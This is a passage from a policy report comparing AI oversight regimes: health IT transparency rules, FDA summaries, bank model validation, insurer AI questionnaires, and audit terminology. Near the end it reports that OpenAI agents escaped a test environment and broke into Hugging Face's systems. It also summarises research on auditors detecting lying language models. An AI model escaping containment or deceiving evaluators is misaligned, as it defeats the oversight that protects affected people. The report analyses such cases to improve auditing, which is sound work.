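ONC also argued that repeal would be fairer to companies. A health record company has to document its sepsis tool, while a technology company that sells a similar tool directly to hospitals does not. Health record companies called this "simply unacceptable", and ONC said its legal powers were too limited to treat both kinds of company alike. The complaint is reasonable, but repeal removes information about the tools that hospitals are most likely to have. Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive models got at least some of them from their health record company.

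The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that deregulation will increase competition and give developers more time to meet hospitals' needs. ONC also cited President Trump's orders to remove barriers to AI and reverse policies based on an earlier AI order. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes six months before that earlier order.

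The California Department of Justice (2026) urged ONC to keep the requirement, citing an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's cost and treated it as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. HTI-1 might have helped because it requires developers to state what a tool outputs. An administrator who read "predicted cost" would have had a reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of need, but would still have had to think of the question.

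The California department had also been asking hospitals about their algorithms since 2022. Many hospitals knew little about how the tools worked and relied on suppliers' assurances that they were unbiased. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. These findings show that hospitals needed more information, but not that HTI-1 provided it. The department said ONC should improve the items instead of scrapping them.

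Its strongest argument concerns discrimination law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care, and its rules require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. HTI-1 requires companies that make health record software to disclose some of this information. After the repeal, the companies will no longer have to disclose it, but hospitals will have the same duty.

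In HTI-5, ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but in October it removed only 14. It still dropped the risk management duty and the source attributes, although Nonalgorithmic says a large majority of commenters opposed losing the latter. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that sell electronic health record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

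The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of saving about $108 million a year indefinitely (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The estimate covers all the changes in the rule, so it doesn't show how much the AI requirements cost.

GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms the December 28 date. The repeal comes at an awkward time for hospitals. The sector's requests for AI policy, which the health department summarised in June, included help with evaluating tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

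### What the FDA checks and what it publishes

The FDA examines evidence about a medical device before the manufacturer can sell it, a step HTI-1 never required for predictive tools. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The public gets only a summary of the detailed submission that the FDA reads.

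Many tools in health records never go through this review. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore in 2024, but hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA authorisation. ONC's argument that the FDA will look after safety is therefore weakest for tools covered by HTI-1 but not by the FDA.

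The public summaries often leave out facts a hospital would want. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) examined documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on 17 points of information, and the average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries contained no performance figure.

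These studies measured what the public can read, so they don't show that the FDA approved devices without evidence. A manufacturer may also tell its customers more than it publishes. But a hospital has little information to compare two devices before contacting their manufacturers.

In January 2025, the FDA published non-binding draft guidance that recommends clearer information on a device's data and performance and includes an example of a model card. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for medical devices do not begin until August 2028.

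### The voluntary model card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, has its own model card. On it, the developer describes the tool's intended use and patients, its data, performance, known risks and biases, and maintenance. CHAI designed the card with HTI-1 in mind, so many of its questions overlap with that rule's. Like the original model card, it relies on the developer to be honest and thorough.

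According to the California Department of Justice, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, adopted the card in 2025. In a CHAI survey with more than 150 responses from members, about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. This is unsurprising because CHAI promotes responsible AI, and it doesn't show how many would read a card or refuse to buy a tool without one.

CHAI also worked with the Joint Commission, the main organisation that accredits American hospitals, on guidance published in September 2025. The voluntary guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and looked for bias, to check that the tool suits local patients, and to monitor it after launch. If the Joint Commission made the guidance a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to demand model cards, and suppliers would find it harder to refuse. Small hospitals might struggle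 to do the local testing, though.

### Three documents about one product

A hospital could have three documents about the same sepsis tool before the end of December if the FDA has authorised the tool as a medical device, a health record company supplies it with its certified software, and the hospital also asks for a CHAI card.

| | Source attributes | FDA summary | CHAI model card |
|---|---|---|---|
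| Why it exists | Condition for certifying record software | Part of the FDA's review of medical devices | Voluntary, or a customer's request |
| Who provides it | Record company | The manufacturer or the FDA, depending on the procedure | Developer |
| What it describes | The tool as supplied with the record | The device as the FDA authorised it | The product the developer wants to sell |
| Who can read it | Selected users of the software | Anyone | Whoever the developer gives it to |
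| After December 28, 2026 | No longer required | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The documents differ because none of the three organisations can set rules for all of the hospital's tools. ONC has authority over certified software, the FDA has authority over medical devices, and CHAI has no legal powers. The documents also have different purposes, so a fact that is essential in one may be absent from another.

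The figures can differ even if every document is accurate. The FDA summary might report that the device caught 80% of sepsis cases in a study at five hospitals. The source attributes might give an area under the curve of 0.83 for a later version, measured on the developer's own data. The CHAI card might report results only for emergency departments. A hospital can't tell which figure is best until it knows the version, patients, sepsis definition and alert threshold behind each one.

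Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. This is good advice for a large health system, which could also insist on a single document that covers all these points. Small hospitals have less bargaining power and are less likely to do their own testing, so they will probably lose the most when the requirement ends.

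## Model validation in banks and AI oversight of insurers

US regulators advise large banks to test each important model before relying on it and to keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. Many hospitals don't do this with their predictive tools. The advice isn't binding, but government examiners inspect banks regularly and can act if a badly managed model makes a bank unsafe. State insurance regulators are developing their own checks on AI, but most of these still consist of asking insurers questions.

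### From SR 11-7 to the 2026 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models, commonly known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve warned of losses from "decisions based on models that are incorrect or misused". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. Banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

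The three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main elements but is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks need it only if they depend on many models or unusually complex ones, or do business beyond ordinary community banking. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies changed the guidance because of their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling.

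The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This includes most machine learning but excludes simple spreadsheet sums and software that only follows fixed rules. Canada's directive covers some rule-based software because it focuses on how decisions affect people. The American guidance focuses on "adverse financial consequences", so it gives banks little reason to worry about wrongly refusing a borrower unless the refusal costs money.

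A bank that follows the guidance keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to judge their risk both individually and together, since models that share a faulty data source could all fail at once. The bank also documents its models, so that work can continue when staff leave and managers can track what reviewers recommended. It gives the most scrutiny to models that affect large sums or serve an important purpose, such as meeting a legal requirement.

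The central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. An analyst who finds a serious error but can't persuade anyone to delay the launch has not provided effective challenge.

### A credit model through validation

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets builds a model that predicts whether a personal loan applicant will default within two years. The developers document the model's purpose, choose the data, and test the model on loans more recent than those used to train it. The bank then gives the model to a separate team of validators, whose work has three parts.

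1. **Conceptual soundness.** The validators examine the design, assumptions and data. They might object that the model learned only from people the bank had accepted, so it knows little about the kinds of applicants the bank used to refuse. If nobody can give a theoretical account of how the model works, the validators can study which inputs drive its scores or compare it with another model.
2. **Outcomes analysis.** They compare predictions with results. For example, if the model gave each of 1,000 past borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should have defaulted. If 62 did, the model underestimated the risk.
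3. **Ongoing monitoring.** After launch, the bank watches for changes that could make the model less accurate. If a new app attracts much younger applicants, for instance, the validators can raise the problem before any of the new loans go bad.

If borrowers defaulted independently, more than about 52 defaults would be unusual, so chance alone does not explain the gap between 40 and 62. But a recession can hurt all borrowers at once, so the validators would have to find out whether the model was wrong from the start or the economy had changed. If riskier borrowers still get worse scores, adjusting the predicted percentages may be enough. Otherwise the developers may need to rebuild the model.

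Banks generally validate a model before first using it. When a business need is urgent, the guidance lets them use it before validation, provided they watch its limitations more closely and add controls, such as a cap on its use.

None of these steps specifically requires validators to compare results by age or race, so they could approve a model that is accurate overall but wrongly refuses many reliable young borrowers. Separate laws prohibit discrimination in lending, and the EU AI Act will require providers of credit-scoring systems to document accuracy for particular groups.

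### Independent of the developers, but inside the bank

The validators are independent of the people who built the model, but they usually work for the same bank, so this is a first-party check. The 2026 guidance warns of conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but adds that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises it. A bank's internal auditors may check whether the whole process works, generally without repeating the validation. The bank can also hire outsiders, and it doesn't have to publish any of the results.

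Like the internal auditors Raji and colleagues described, in-house validators have good access but answer to their employer. At banks, unlike most companies, government examiners can read the validators' reports and ask why a manager overruled them. In June 2026, regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

Although SR 11-7 was only guidance, banks took it very seriously, largely because of examinations. An examiner who finds a serious weakness can demand a correction, and a bank that ignores the demand risks a worse supervisory rating or an enforcement order. Banks also have their own reason to validate credit models, because they lose money when they misjudge who will repay.

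The threat from examiners may now be weaker. The 2026 guidance states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not. Regulators can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model management. But an examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model has to show that this is unsafe, which is much easier after the loans have gone bad.

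In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Large banks will probably keep their validation teams because bad models can lose them money, but they may spend less on checking models whose failures would mainly hurt customers.

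Smaller banks depend more on state examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Generative AI

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's machine-learning credit model but not a generative AI chatbot that advises the bank's customers, even if the chatbot does more harm.

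The usual validation methods don't work well for chatbots. A credit model makes a prediction that later proves right or wrong, while a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may update it without the bank doing anything. These are good reasons to write different guidance, but they do less to justify having none. In April the agencies had only a plan to ask the public for information.

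The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The framework suggests judging risk by the possible consequences, the amount of human oversight and how much the bank lets the system do on its own. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

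The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" approves each output or action before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" watches the system and can step in. The second suits a fraud detector that handles thousands of payments a minute, but only if the person watching has a realistic chance of stopping a mistake.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Examiners therefore have better questions to ask about a payment agent, but no specific standard for it to meet. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly and may have to do so soon, since regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks in October (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

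### Models from outside suppliers

A bank that buys its credit model may never see the code, the training data or the method, because the supplier treats them as trade secrets. The agencies acknowledge this but still advise the bank to understand the model's design and to validate it, in-house or through an outside firm. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes.

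The bank can do outcomes analysis without the supplier's confidential information, by comparing the scores with whether its own borrowers repaid. The supermarket chain has much less data for checking whether its CV-ranking software ranks applicants well. Conceptual soundness is harder for the bank to assess. If the supplier won't disclose which loans the model was trained on, the validators may not discover until the next recession that the training data didn't include one.

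Confidentiality rules also restrict what banks can share with their suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with suppliers where necessary, so that banks can answer examiners fully. The request is sensible because the supplier may be the only one who knows the answer. The association also asked for clearer guidance on how the rules for models and for suppliers apply to AI. In September 2026, regulators proposed new guidance on managing suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

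### The insurance bulletin and the evaluation tool

States regulate insurance in the US, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that each commissioner can issue to insurers in their state. Commissioners who issue it expect insurers to have a written AI programme covering governance, risk management, notice to consumers and oversight of suppliers, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025). The bulletin is meant to prevent unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling. Regulators may ask for documentation of the programme during an investigation, as Kennedys' *Understanding the NAIC Model AI Bulletin* explains.

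By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance, according to NAIC (2026). Adoption has slowed sharply, and Hawaii is the only state that joined after March 2025.

A written programme doesn't tell a regulator which models an insurer uses or what they do. The NAIC has therefore been developing a questionnaire with four parts, which a draft of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation* sets out:

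| Exhibit | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI models it uses in each area, such as pricing and claims, and how many affect consumers or have a material financial impact |
| B | How it governs AI, including the board's role, testing and suppliers |
| C | Details of high-risk models, including their limitations, the latest tests and any action by regulators |
| D | The data its models use, such as medical records, driving behaviour, social media or voice analysis, and who supplied it |

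A regulator can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. Exhibit C is the weak point because the insurer decides what counts as high-risk and could leave out a model that helps decide whether to pay claims. But Exhibit A would still show that the insurer has claims models that affect consumers, and the regulator could ask why Exhibit C lists none of them.

Twelve states have been testing the questionnaire since March 2026, and their officials met almost weekly, according to NAIC (2026). PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that some states used it in scheduled examinations and others sent it to insurers separately. The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment before considering a final version at its fall meeting. It also broadened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine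 Learning*.

Trade groups for most kinds of insurers criticised the tool in a joint letter, and InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that they wanted the pilot to be voluntary. A commissioner replied that the NAIC had no authority to make any state take part (NAIC, 2025). This only partly addresses the insurers' objection, because a state that joins can use its examination powers to make insurers answer.

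Colorado goes further than the bulletin. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and its regulation requires insurers to document how they test for this. The banking guidance doesn't specifically include such documentation among validators' tasks. The regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state amended it in October 2025. InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024) described Colorado's rules as more prescriptive than the bulletin. Colorado's insurance rules are separate from the state's general AI law, and the repeal of that law's impact assessment requirements did not remove them.

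### Whether other sectors could copy finance

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. He is writing about banks, but his argument raises the question of whether hospitals, employers and AI developers could adopt the same approach.

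Other organizations can't easily validate models the way banks do, partly because their outcomes are often less clear. A bank has records of thousands of earlier borrowers who either repaid or didn't. A supermarket chain can see how the people it hired perform, but its managers may disagree about who is good at the job. A frontier developer that wants to know whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe has almost no past catastrophes to compare with its predictions. Hospitals are closer to banks, because doctors can usually establish whether a patient developed sepsis, although they may define it differently.

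Few sectors have anything like bank examiners, some of whom are based permanently at the largest banks. New York City's inspectors mostly waited for complaints about hiring tools, and no official routinely visits employers to read their validation reports. Creating an inspectorate for every industry would be expensive. Adding questions about AI to existing inspections, as insurance regulators are doing, is cheaper. The Joint Commission could do the same when it accredits hospitals.

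Companies in other sectors may also have less reason than banks to check their own models. A bank with a bad credit model eventually has to write off loans, but an employer that rejects a good applicant rarely finds out. In-house validation would therefore probably be weaker in hiring than in lending, even if both used the same procedures.

Other sectors could still copy effective challenge without a new law or an inspectorate. A large employer could give someone who neither built nor chose its CV-ranking software the job of testing it every year and the authority to stop its use. But the employer could withdraw that authority after an unwelcome result, and no examiner would question the decision.

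## What the cases share and where they differ

A bank's validators, a New York bias auditor and a Canadian official with a questionnaire all check AI systems, but they look for different things and have different powers. The ten main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who checks | What | When | Against what | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department, with peer review from Level II | A system and the decisions it supports | Before launch and after changes | A scored questionnaire | The assessment | More safeguards |
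| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | The deployer | A system in use | Yearly and after major changes | Seven required topics | A short summary | Report any discrimination to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider; some deployers assess rights | The system and its use | Before sale and before first use | The Act's requirements | An entry in a database | Fix the system before selling it; possible fines |
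| New York City | An outside auditor | A hiring tool's results by sex and race | Yearly | No threshold | A summary | Nothing under this law |
| EU platform audits | An outside firm | The company's compliance | Yearly | The law and the platform's own benchmarks | Redacted reports | A response within a month; possible fines |
| Illinois | An outside auditor | The developer's compliance and controls | Yearly from 2028 | The law and the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report | Possible penalties |
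| ISO/IEC 42001 | A private certifier | How an organisation manages AI | Yearly | The standard | Usually just the certificate | No certificate until the company corrects the problem |
| Foundation model documents | The developer | A model | At release | Lists of topics, some of them compulsory | System cards and summaries | Nothing automatic |
| US health record software (until December 28, 2026) | The record company | A predictive tool | When supplied | 31 items | Nothing | The hospital decides |
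| US bank guidance | The bank's validators, with examiners behind them | A model and its use | Before use, then continuously | Sound design and actual outcomes | Nothing | Changes to the model or limits on its use |

None of the ten schemes sets a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. They require someone to measure, describe or explain a system, but leave the organisation, or later a regulator or court, to decide what is acceptable. A good result under any of them is therefore weak evidence that a system is good enough. Where a scheme relies on an outside auditor or certifier, a company with an interest in the result chooses and pays that auditor or certifier.

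### Conflicting terms

In New York, the auditor divides one group's selection rate by another's, and the audit is complete whatever the result. *Null Compliance* prefers the term "disparate impact study", because the law's "bias audit" measures only one kind of bias and only by race and sex. In the EU, the auditor of a large platform gives an opinion on whether the company obeyed the law. In Illinois, the auditor will also have to assess the developer's internal controls.

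Researchers also disagree about what "audit" means. Kim and colleagues use it for tests of the technology, and use "assurance" for work that also covers the organisation's processes. They chose "assurance" partly because people associate audits with punishment after something has gone wrong. Some of the research they cite uses "audit" for both kinds of work.

The word "independent" is used just as loosely. A bank's validators can count as independent because they didn't build the model, even though they work for the bank. A New York auditor must come from outside the employer, but the employer can pay for the audit. METR's evaluators are employed by METR but work in Anthropic's offices. All of them could claim to satisfy a law that required an "independent" check without defining the term.

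"Impact", "risk" and "rights" assessments differ in which harms they cover and who suffers them. Canada's impact assessment covers effects on health, income and the environment, while Colorado's would have concentrated on discrimination. California's risk assessment is about consumers' privacy, an EU platform's is about harm to society, and a bank's validators are concerned mainly with the bank's own losses. The EU's rights assessment covers a wide range of harms, but most private employers are exempt from it.

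This confusion can mislead even specialists. The chapter *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, the ability to evaluate the system against a standard. But it also says that notified bodies will evaluate hiring and education systems through external audits. Under the AI Act, the companies that make those systems will assess them themselves.

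Even finding the current definition can be difficult. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of how laws and standards use those two terms, found references to different versions of the same document and definitions credited to the wrong source.

### What researchers call an audit

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about auditing system integration, or how a model works with the data, software and people around it. The paper compares AI with aviation, where such audits are compulsory. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing changed the control software without adequate review and pilots had not learned to counter its errors.

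The CV-ranking software could fail in a similar way, though with less serious consequences. Even if the model works well, the shortlist may be poor because the application form garbles foreign qualifications or recruiters stop reading at the twentieth name.

The 58 documents propose or use more than 28 approaches and assess 33 different qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and trust. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", and most of those don't state what position or qualifications the auditor should have. Nearly three-quarters take an internal approach. Many treat a model's performance as the performance of the whole system. One paper, presented as an audit of systems for detecting skin cancer, measured only the models. Only four of the 58 assess oversight, which includes whether someone has clear authority to overrule the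 system.

Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. That seems right for the research literature, but about two-thirds of the documents they reviewed propose a method instead of applying one. Their search also ended in November 2024 and excluded ISO's standards, so the review is a poor guide to what accounting firms and certifiers do now.

### One product in New York, Denver and Frankfurt

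Suppose that in early 2028 a private bank starts using a CV-screening product for jobs in New York, Denver and Frankfurt. A software company built the product on another company's general-purpose model and first sold it that year, so the EU's exemption for older systems doesn't apply. Recruiters open only the twenty CVs it ranks highest, which probably brings the product under New York's law.

| | New York | Denver | Frankfurt |
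|---|---|---|---|
| Results by group | An outside bias audit from the past year | None required | The software company's own tests |
| Information from the software company | None required | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions | Instructions for use, with accuracy and foreseeable risks |
| Bank's assessment of possible harm | None | None | Data protection impact assessment |
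| What applicants must learn | That the bank will use the tool, ten business days ahead | That the bank uses the tool and, within 30 days of a rejection, what part it played | At least that the bank uses the system |
| Records | Audit summary online until six months after last use | Three years | System logs for at least six months |

In New York, no one may use the product without an audit, as Mayuga (2025), the city's commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports that the auditing firm Eticas has written software to streamline the work. An opinion on whether a platform had reduced the risks to children would be much harder to automate.

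Colorado's act requires a bank to tell rejected applicants how to find out the AI product's name, version and developer, and how to ask for a human review. The act also lets lenders reuse the notices required by federal credit law, if those contain everything the act requires. That is sensible, but those notices concern loans, so employers can't use them when they reject job applicants.

The Frankfurt duties come from the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bank must assign trained staff to oversee the product and monitor how it works, though it meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules for financial institutions. It would need a fundamental rights impact assessment for credit scoring, but it doesn't need one for hiring because a private bank's hiring is not a public service. Germany's many savings banks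 organised under public law would probably need one for both.

The bank can reuse some of this work. The software company could write one product description for Denver and Frankfurt, covering intended uses, limitations and training data. The bank must use the European instructions in its data protection assessment. A single notice could serve all three cities if the bank sent it ten business days ahead and included each city's instructions.

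The New York audit is harder to reuse. It uses American racial categories and, unless the vendor has pooled its data, covers mostly American applicants. The Frankfurt office may have no data on ethnicity, and if it collects any to look for bias, it must delete the data afterwards.

The software company's figures may not help either. The company might report in its instructions that the product agrees with experienced recruiters on 85% of CVs, and the impact ratio in the New York audit is 0.92, based on the median score. The Frankfurt office could not use either figure to work out how many women to expect in its top twenty.

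None of the three laws requires anyone to check whether the people the product ranks highly turn out to be good at the job. The European accuracy figure comes closest, but it depends on what the software company counted as a correct ranking. The laws also don't guarantee the bank separate results for older or disabled applicants. New York's audit leaves these groups out, Colorado requires no tests, and the European instructions must give results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

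Another gap is between the product and its underlying model. If the model's maker updates it, the rankings could change while the New York audit is still less than a year old. Colorado requires the software company to tell the bank about material updates, but its definition of "developer" probably excludes the model's maker unless the maker marketed the model for such decisions or agreed to this use. In the EU, the model's maker and the software company must agree in writing on what information and access the software company gets. But Davis and colleagues found that developers of general-purpose models and the companies building on them rarely tested the model and product together. They also mention that Belo, an Argentine financial company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts.

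The bank already employs validators who could investigate all this. But the US guidance for them is mainly about financial losses and excludes generative AI, so they may never look at the hiring product.

If the bank tried to avoid the paperwork by having recruiters ask a general chatbot to rank the CVs, it could have to do the conformity assessment itself, because the AI Act treats anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as its provider. Hiring in more places would add more rules. National Law Review (2026) reports notice duties in Illinois since January 2026 and a broad new AI law in Connecticut.

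### Which differences matter

Some differences are only in wording. "Provider" and "developer" mean nearly the same thing, and the software company's "known limitations" in Denver overlap heavily with the "foreseeable circumstances" affecting accuracy in Frankfurt. A table matching the two sets of terms would save work without changing anyone's duties.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) try something similar for risks in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They say at least 74 competing risk classifications exist. They match one risk, that a model reveals personal information, to seven frameworks. Four matches are exact, two are close, and the match to the EU AI Act is narrow because the matched provision concerns attacks on confidentiality.

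They then apply their grading to published results on how often a 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed an email address it had received earlier. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three. The method grades a model on its worst result, so GPT-4 gets an E, the lowest grade. An auditor who averaged the three rates would report 45% and miss how quickly leaks increase as examples are added.

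Galdon Clavell and colleagues claim that one mapped risk can supply evidence for all seven frameworks "at the conceptual level". But the bank could reuse the test results and not necessarily the grade, which depends on Eticas's thresholds. Eticas publishes its risk categories but keeps most of its thresholds private, so another firm could use the same categories and still give a different grade.

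Other differences exist for good reasons. An auditor looking for unequal treatment and one looking for deception need different resources, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, show experimentally. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far each could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The auditors had three tasks:

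- **Measuring unfairness.** They estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and larger auditors helped more than access to the model's internal workings.
- **Catching a cheating developer.** They had to detect when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Internal access was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** They judged whether four large language models were lying. Some internal access was crucial, but further access added little and did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

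The first two experiments used small models the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for commercial products. But the results are a good argument against applying the same access rule to every audit. A New York auditor would probably gain more from complete records on applicants than from access to the product's internal workings. An Illinois auditor who suspects a developer of manipulating its evidence may need to look inside the model, and extra data may not make up for being refused that access, however much the developer provides.

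Common terms would not fix missing evidence or weak enforcement. Even if everyone in New York agreed on what a bias audit is, the city still wouldn't know which employers need one. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

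In a more alarming case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident because the law's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to cover it.

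### One shared standard or separate rules

The best precedent for a shared standard is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which lets regulators in several countries rely on the same inspection of a manufacturer. Davis and colleagues cite it as evidence that harmonised audits can give authorities full access to what they are auditing. An AI equivalent would help small suppliers most, since a software start-up is less able than a large bank to pay three sets of lawyers.

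Industry groups go further and want agreed standards before any audits become compulsory. In support, BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* quotes the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, which called the lack of agreed standards a barrier to assurance. But the agency still recommended third-party requirements for high-risk uses.

Waiting for standards is risky. In the EU, late standards helped to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). Companies that want to avoid the rules also have little reason to help the committees finish the standards sooner.

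New York began requiring audits in 2023 without an agreed standard. Many of the audits have been poor, but because employers had to publish them, researchers found out how much the results depend on missing data and the choice of cutoff. If an international standard had adopted New York's method at the start, the same mistakes would have spread wherever the standard was used. New York's experience is the strongest evidence for letting cities and sectors experiment. But experiments have to run long enough to produce results, and Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before any company had to write one.

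The sensible compromise is to standardise the facts that documents report and the way auditors behave, but leave thresholds and access to each sector. Every document could state the product's version and intended use, who tested it and on whom, and how they calculated each figure. All auditors could follow the same rules on conflicts of interest. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes something similar for tests of robustness, which is how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs. It recommends standard definitions and metrics but would let auditors use different tools if the results are comparable.

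Legislators can also reduce duplication by accepting work done under other laws, as Colorado does with federal credit notices and the EU can with some product rules. This is less elegant than a single standard, but legislators can do it before such a standard is finished.

### Why organisations follow some rules and ignore others

A legal penalty alone is a poor predictor of compliance. New York can fine employers daily, yet researchers found only 18 audits among 391 employers. SR 11-7 was only guidance, but banks took it seriously, largely because examiners asked about their models.

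A clear scope seems to matter more. The EU's platform rules resemble New York's in requiring a yearly outside audit and publication, but the European Commission names each company that must comply, while New York employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Nearly all the companies the Commission named have published audits, and anyone can notice when one hasn't, as with Temu. The comparison is imperfect because the EU's fines are far larger and its rules cover a small number of rich companies instead of thousands of employers.

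A central repository also helps, mainly by making omissions visible. Britain's repository received few records until publication became compulsory. Canada has a public repository for its assessments too, but without a list of the systems that need an assessment, outsiders can't tell which assessments are missing.

A government that could make only one improvement should probably define more clearly who must comply, because an inspector can't pursue a missing document without knowing who owes it. The next priority would be an examiner who actively checks compliance. The ten schemes differ in too many ways to prove this order, but New York may soon provide a better test. The city has given its enforcement agency more staff and money without changing the law's definition of a hiring tool. Many more audits over the next two years would mean that weak enforcement was the main problem, but if employers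 keep answering that the law doesn't apply to them, the council will have to rewrite the definition.
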